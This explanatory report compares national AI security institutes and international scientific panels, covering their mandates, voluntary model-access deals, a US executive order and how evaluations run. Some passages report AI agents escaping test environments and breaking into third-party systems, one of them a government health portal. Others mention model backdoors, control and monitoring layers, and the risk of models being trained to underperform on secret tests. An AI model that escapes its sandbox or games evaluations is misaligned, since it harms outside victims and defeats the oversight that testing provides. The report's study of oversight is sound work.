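# National AI security institutes and international scientific panels: two ways of overseeing frontier AI

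## What are the two kinds of body, and where did they come from?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Two kinds of public body now assess these models for governments. A national institute is a state body that tests frontier models and advises its own government on their risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the first, and the US has a counterpart inside its Department of Commerce. An international panel is a group of experts from many countries that assesses the evidence on AI and reports to many governments. The two main ones are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the expert group, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that produces the International AI Safety Report.

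Both kinds of body respond to the complaint that the companies building frontier AI know far more about it than governments do. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work.) The paper also said that developers had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and that competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they told each other.

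A year later the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group convened by the UN Secretary-General, described a different gap. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contrasts companies that have expensive AI laboratories with the rest of the world. The group sampled seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. A body that tests models suits the British government's wish to see inside the laboratories. Much of the UN's membership had no part even in discussing what others had seen there, and a body that pools and explains what researchers already know suits that problem.

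### Testing a model and assessing the evidence

Testing means running models to get results that nobody could have looked up, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did in a recent piece of work. It measured the hacking abilities of leading closed models and leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

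An international panel weighs existing studies together to say what is known, disputed and unknown, a method called evidence synthesis. It does not run models itself. If a government asked how far open models trail closed ones, the panel would compare UK AISI's figure with other measurements, check whether they all measured the same thing, and say how much confidence the answer deserves.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 considered whether AI models might become dangerous in themselves, with no malicious person directing them, a question that no single test can settle. Kyle (2025), then the UK's science and technology secretary, cited the report in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He concluded from it that governments must take the possibility seriously, and added that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk. Officials can use such a finding to decide which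 risks to worry about, but not to decide whether a particular model is fit for release.

The UK government conceded at the start that testing has limits. Evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities or fail to show that its safeguards work, so the institute would never designate a system as "safe". A panel's synthesis also has limits, because it can only be as recent as the studies it draws on and can't include results that a company or an institute keeps private unless somebody shares them with the panel.

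### Bletchley, November 2023

The British institute and the international report both came out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

The institute built on an existing body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October to replace the Taskforce. The institute's founding paper, published on the second day of the summit, gave it a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

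The paper also gives the case for doing this within government. Companies tested their own models, but to no common standard, and only governments could run the tests on matters of national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to find out whether a model gives real help towards a chemical weapon, testers have to know what real help would look like.

The same week, Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for the summit, announced a US AI Safety Institute. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes it as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

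The report was the summit's other product. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair recorded that the 29 countries represented, including China and the United States, and the European Union had agreed to support an independent scientific report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to chair it. The writers would summarise the best existing research and name priorities for further research, but would produce no new material and make no policy recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio said the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. An interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, in time for the next summit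 in Seoul, according to Buckley's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* (2024).

The UK government announced the two bodies together on the closing day of the Bletchley summit. One would test models before and after release, and the other would write a report to build shared understanding. Nobody there seems to have thought of them as rivals. The British institute also housed the report's secretariat, and ministers expected the institute's research to inform the report. There were probably practical reasons for having both. Testing needs state secrets and the cooperation of companies, which one government can arrange far more easily than thirty. But governments such as China's and Brazil's were never going to accept a British agency's test results as a neutral account of the science, whereas they might accept a report by experts from many countries.

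### The UN's route to a panel

The UN's effort began on 26 October 2023, by coincidence the day of Sunak's announcement, when the Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body for twelve months. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. Its final report, published on 19 September 2024, made seven recommendations, the first of which was an international scientific panel.

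The Advisory Body proposed an ambitious panel, modelled on the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also issue quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports whenever a new risk emerged. A new AI office in the UN Secretariat would support it.

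Three days after the report came out, the General Assembly decided in principle to create such a panel, as part of a wider agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Settling the terms took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August, created a more limited panel than the Advisory Body had proposed. The panel produces one summary report a year, and thematic briefs if it sees a need for them. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and must not cover military AI. The Assembly dropped the proposed quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks, and asked the Secretary-General to staff the panel from existing resources.

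Losing the extra reports probably matters most, because a body that reports annually will often describe a situation that has already passed. UK AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models, for example, shrank by some months in about a year. The Assembly partly made up for this by allowing the Panel to update it in person up to twice a year. According to Minkara (2026), the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the first report was due that July at a new annual UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

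### From "safety" to "security"

While the UN was still negotiating, the two oldest national institutes changed their names, and to some extent their business.

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute's founding paper had listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four priorities for evaluation. Kyle now wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that other programmes in his department were handling them.

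People disagreed about how much this changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, saw a shift away from safety and towards national security. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian noted that the change came days after Britain and the US refused to sign a declaration on ethical and inclusive AI at a summit in Paris.

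Birtwhistle has the stronger case on paper, because part of a stated priority disappeared. But the cut was smaller than the new name suggests. The 2023 list had included loss of control, the danger that people can no longer constrain what a model does. Kyle still addressed that danger, and cited the International AI Safety Report on it. The institute also still studies how AI models persuade people, which the founding paper placed partly under societal impacts.

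The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" seems to have been dropped late. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described a draft announcement that kept the word and largely the same duties.

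The duties did change. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) had included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy. None of these is among the tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. The word "demonstrable" narrows the scope considerably, and loss of control, which Kyle had defended as a risk that nobody yet fully understands, fits badly under it.

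Lutnick also directed the center to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including the possibility of hidden backdoors, and to follow the state of international competition. The 2025 center was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, whereas the 2023 institute had been meant to align its work with similar institutes in allied nations.

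Carvao (2025) saw all this as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*). MacKenzie welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao is right about most of the changes, but MacKenzie is right that the core mission remains, since a unit inside NIST still evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities.

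A further renaming in autumn 2026 changed much less. An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced "Super Intelligence" (SI) as the administration's name for all AI. The term does not imply superhuman abilities. Friesen's NASA page *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, since updated) cites the order as the reason for its own change of wording. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

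### What oversight consists of

Oversight of frontier AI covers everything a public authority does to learn what AI developers are building and to act on what it learns. That includes gathering information, advising, setting standards and compelling developers to act. These bodies can do some of these things without the others, so the common statement that they "oversee" frontier AI can mislead.

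Institutes and panels all produce findings, by testing or synthesis, and give advice. UK AISI, for example, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The UN Panel advises every member state through its annual report. Fewer bodies help to set standards. CAISSI helps industry develop voluntary standards, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.

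Hardly any of these bodies can compel a developer, under threat of penalty, to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Their founders mostly intended this limit. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick's May 2025 remark about AI models that "we're not going to regulate it". The General Assembly ruled out prescription in the UN Panel's terms. The Advisory Body foresaw that AI might one day require international monitoring, verification and enforcement, but left those "harder functions" until the risks became more acute.

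The gap matters in practice because UK AISI's research depends on access to frontier models, which in 2023 rested on a pledge that the leading companies could withdraw. The arrangement is under strain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that calls for regulation have grown louder and that the institute is in a delicate position.

The table lists the four main bodies. UK AISI began under the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page.

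| Body | Founded | Parent | Size | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office | £100 million initial investment in its predecessor, the Taskforce | Evaluations of frontier models, many before release |
| CAISSI | Announced November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | One center within NIST | Evaluations for national-security risks; voluntary standards |
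| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | UK government, on behalf of the countries at Bletchley | Experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN | A synthesis of research on general-purpose AI |
| UN Panel | Resolution of August 2025; members appointed February 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 members | One summary report a year |

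## What are national institutes charged with, and what can they require?

UK AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government, the institute also does research and develops and tests ways of reducing those risks. It may examine models from any country, and in 2025 Kyle instructed it to take a leading role in testing them, whether open or closed.

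The institute began by testing models for one government and is now starting to write standards that it hopes others will adopt. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

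### UK AISI's place in government, staff and money

In 2025 the institute was still an ordinary division (a directorate) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. On 21 July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the department and move AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

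The reasons given in a government fact sheet published the next day, *Machinery of Government changes*, were about using AI more and had little to do with testing it. Burnham wanted AI strategy at the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce would look for gains in growth and public services. The Cabinet Office would also lead the use of AI across the civil service, and the institute moved as part of the same "step change".

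The fact sheet sets no date for the transfer, but it had evidently happened in practice by 23 September, when the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The appointment also shows how close the institute now is to the Prime Minister. Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She is now the institute's vice-chair and advises the AI Taskforce on security.

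The institute has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan is the AI minister and now has a seat at the cabinet table.

The institute's budget is easy to overstate, because ministers announce it together with other things. Burnham's office said on 30 November 2026 that the Budget had put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. (The Budget itself was on 28 October.) UK AISI gets £120 million of new money, just under a quarter of that sum. The other security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) are:

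- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for using their models.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents in cyber defence.

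With the institute's share, these come to £415 million. The remaining £85 million presumably includes the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reports a total of more than £700 million, which also includes support for British technology firms.

Accounts of the institute's earlier funding also differ. Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. Burnham's office said the new £500 million was on top of £200 million from the same review. The £240 million and £200 million figures may cover different things. With either amount, the institute is well funded compared with similar bodies, and Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

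### Access to models in Britain

No British law requires developers to give UK AISI access to their models. Developers still give it voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In the November announcement, Burnham asked companies only to be transparent and to work with the institute.

This kind of access can easily stop. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to some US organisations.

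The interruption was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, Narayan said the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

Muncaster writes that the administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the US. Politico's word, "asked", is probably more accurate, since a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. But a request was enough to stop access, because UK AISI had no right to it. A statute granting that right might not have helped much. Parliament can bind a company that does business in Britain, but an American developer given conflicting instructions by the British and US governments would very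 likely have followed the US government's.

Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the next opportunity is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would require essential services, data centres and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would fine those that don't comply. In October Narayan announced AI amendments on reporting serious incidents and near misses, and on reviewing serious incidents afterwards. The bill is not yet law, and even with the amendments it would not give the institute a right to test a model. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would work only if the rules made clear which organisations they covered, which models counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident.

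### CAISSI's six duties

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the center, which is the main point of contact in the US government for companies that want commercial AI systems tested.

**Guidelines and standards.** The center works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards, and the law does not require companies to follow either the guidelines or the standards.

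**Agreements and unclassified evaluations.** The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. But in June 2026 the president gave the classified testing of hacking ability to other agencies.

**Comparing countries.** The center assesses the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It recently assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Because the weights are public, the center did not need Z.ai's consent to test the model. It can test many of China's best models more freely than unreleased American ones.

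The center is charged with looking for security flaws in adversaries' AI systems, which can make them dangerous to use however capable they are. It checks for vulnerabilities, foreign influence, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and can trigger later.

The center develops tests and runs them with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

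The center still has the task, assigned in 2025, of resisting foreign rules on American technology. It also works with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The last of these duties is in tension with the others. If Britain passed a law requiring American developers to submit their models to UK AISI, CAISI might have to oppose it, even though UK AISI is its closest counterpart. A reasonable argument for the duty is that developers would spend a great deal of time on testing if every country required a different test. But this argument supports common standards, which countries could also reach without American dominance.

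### The voluntary agreements

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. The earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

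On 5 May 2026 the center, then still called CAISI, narrowed the second gap by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarises the terms. Government evaluators may test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. Developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. These versions matter because evaluators learn little from a model's refusal about what it could do for someone who got round it.

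By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

The agreements cover five companies, including most of the leading American developers but not Meta. They specify little about what happens after a bad result. The two sides share information to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company decides for itself how to respond to a worrying finding.

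### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks, but its third section sets up a government review of new models before release. The review has four steps, according to the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. A group of agencies develops a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
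2. The NSA's director makes that determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who also get the model early. The purpose is partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find and mend its own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

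The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, and public release may come later. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless stresses how much the order sets up, and calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment. That overlooks CAISI, which had already been doing such tests under the same administration and had signed three new agreements only four weeks before the order. The order did change who is in charge. The section mentions the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only as one of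 those to consult, through NIST's director.

The review also measures only hacking ability. A model that could help make a biological weapon, or that resisted human control, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too tight, or if 30 days were too short to find the problems. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target.

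### Who sets the standard, and who may see it

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the threshold is badly chosen, the people who chose it will keep judging models against it.

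The order's wording is looser than Liu's objection suggests. Read literally, it has the NSA's director determine the threshold but leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a given model meets it. Other agencies also help design the tests. But Liu's worry still applies, because the NSA has the most relevant expertise and outsiders cannot check how the agencies divide the work.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Published tests would show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA takes most seriously, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than two dozen other organisations, which are critics of the secrecy, sent Trump a letter on 9 September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be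 legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

But the administration was also still keeping the voluntary framework confidential more than a month after the deadline for designing it. The letter's signatories argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the rules to legislate. The need to keep the tests secret does not justify withholding the framework, because publishing which organisations may become trusted partners, or what a developer has to do to take part, would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack.

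Liu's proposals would keep the tests classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. They could catch technical errors but might be slower to say that the NSA had set the wrong threshold.

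The government also has stronger tools outside the order, and can sometimes stop a release even though CAISSI cannot. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

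### The summer incidents and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. Tests of hacking ability normally take place in a closed environment with practice targets. If the environment has a way out to the internet, a capable model can find it and attack real systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered third parties' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

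Governments were among the victims. An OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Baker told Muncaster that detecting and disclosing this took months. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

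In these cases, the dangerous event happened during testing, so a review that begins shortly before release may begin too late. Outsiders also depended on the companies to tell them about it. In Britain, Narayan responded by giving UK AISI the new task of working out, with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department, how to contain incidents caused by AI agents.

Washington's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company training or deploying frontier models should have:

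- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should also keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

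The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. As written, the first layer goes further than Executive Order 14409, because it applies during training and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But the reports go no further than the board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to tell CAISSI anything.

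A White House task force is now following up on the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A few days earlier, the task force had said that developers "must" report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. It is doubtful that this is legally binding, because neither the accord nor the executive order can make it so.

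On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team and hire an external auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Faisal notes that a company will face no penalty for missing a date. The companies also hire their own auditors, so the value of the audits will depend a good deal on what each contract lets the auditor see and publish.

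### Other countries, and the EU's legal power

Like UK AISI, most other national institutes rely on cooperation, but they are much smaller. The table lists the main ones and, for comparison, the EU AI Office, which is a regulator.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Where it sits | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Voluntary |
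| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (May 2024) | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Voluntary |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | A state electronics research institute | Voluntary; a ministry holds the legal powers |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | The federal industry department | Voluntary |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced January 2025) | A network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission | Voluntary |
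| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | A network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies | Voluntary; a separate regulator holds the legal powers |
| European Union | AI Office (2024) | European Commission | Compulsory for general-purpose models on the EU market |

South Korea and China both have compulsory rules, but bodies other than their national institutes administer them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and manage their risks and send the results to the science ministry. The fines are small, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. In China, the Cyberspace Administration has since August 2023 required a security assessment before a company opens a generative AI service that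 could sway public opinion. This requirement gives the agency power over releases, but the rules behind it mostly concern what a chatbot may say.

The EU AI Office comes closest to an institute with legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of any general-purpose model on the European market. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, to investigate "systemic risk", meaning danger on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

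To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can require the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Office's authority also depends on a model's connection to the European market, so a developer that tests a dangerous model internally, or sells it only in America, may never have to show it to the Office. The models involved in the summer's break-ins were still being tested, and it is uncertain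 whether the Office could have demanded to see them.

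## How does a national institute test a frontier model?

CAISSI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, is easy to follow because the center published its settings along with its results. The report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), appeared under the center's previous name, CAISI. The center did not need Z.ai's consent, but it did need American developers' help to run their models for comparison.

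Another institute might have done the work differently. Consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, so it did not have to send its test questions to Z.ai. But the results may not hold for Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test and which may have different safeguards.

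The American models were harder to get in the form needed for testing. Closed models usually have two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and separate programs scan the conversation and block anything that looks dangerous. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with those programs switched off. The voluntary agreements matter most for access to these versions, which the public cannot get.

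CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 could hack, whether it would help with hacking and sensitive biology, and whether an outsider could take control of it while it was working for someone else. It also measured general ability in mathematics, science and programming. The choice of tests follows Lutnick's instructions about "demonstrable risks" quite closely, and CAISI did not test for loss of control.

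To test for each danger, an institute needs a task that a computer can run and score. For hacking, CAISI used ExploitBench, a benchmark developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Software then checks for 16 signs of progress, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Partial credit is useful because a model that gets most of the way to a working attack is more worrying than one that can't start.

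A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, testers connect it to a program that carries out the commands it writes, shows it the output and prompts it for the next step. CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and limited how long each attempt could run. The limit was 300 messages on ExploitBench and a million weighted tokens on some other tasks (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Each output token counted as 1, each new input token as 0.23, and every input token, new or reread, as a further 0.02. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 18.5 million, a million of them new, would have reached the limit.

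A small budget makes a model that makes slow but steady progress look weak, and a setup mistake can do the same to any model. To guard against mistakes, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower.

An agent with hacking skills may also escape the test, as several did in the summer of 2026. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Testers should set up technical controls beforehand and watch for unexpected activity. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence and check that the containment works before resuming. The practices also include reporting incidents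 to the government.

The last steps are feedback and publication. The developer of an unreleased closed model can respond to feedback by retraining the model or adding another safeguard. Feedback on GLM-5.2 could achieve much less, because Z.ai might improve its next model but could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. CAISI dated its public assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release.

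### Question sets, agent tasks and safeguard tests

The easiest test to run is an automated set of questions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that normally require graduate-level knowledge. A computer can mark the answers in moments, and hundreds of models have taken the same test. But the best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model, scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, but on ExploitBench they scored 21.4% and 57.2% respectively. A government that looked only at the GPQA-Diamond scores would have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had caught up.

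Agent tasks separate the models better because they require many steps in a row. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must carry out a 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute also uses shorter tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. These range from tasks for somebody with no security training to ones for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

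The long tasks are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. When a model gets stuck at step 11, it may lack the hacking skill for that step, or it may have lost track of its plan. UK AISI can't tell which just from the number of steps completed, and it treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks.

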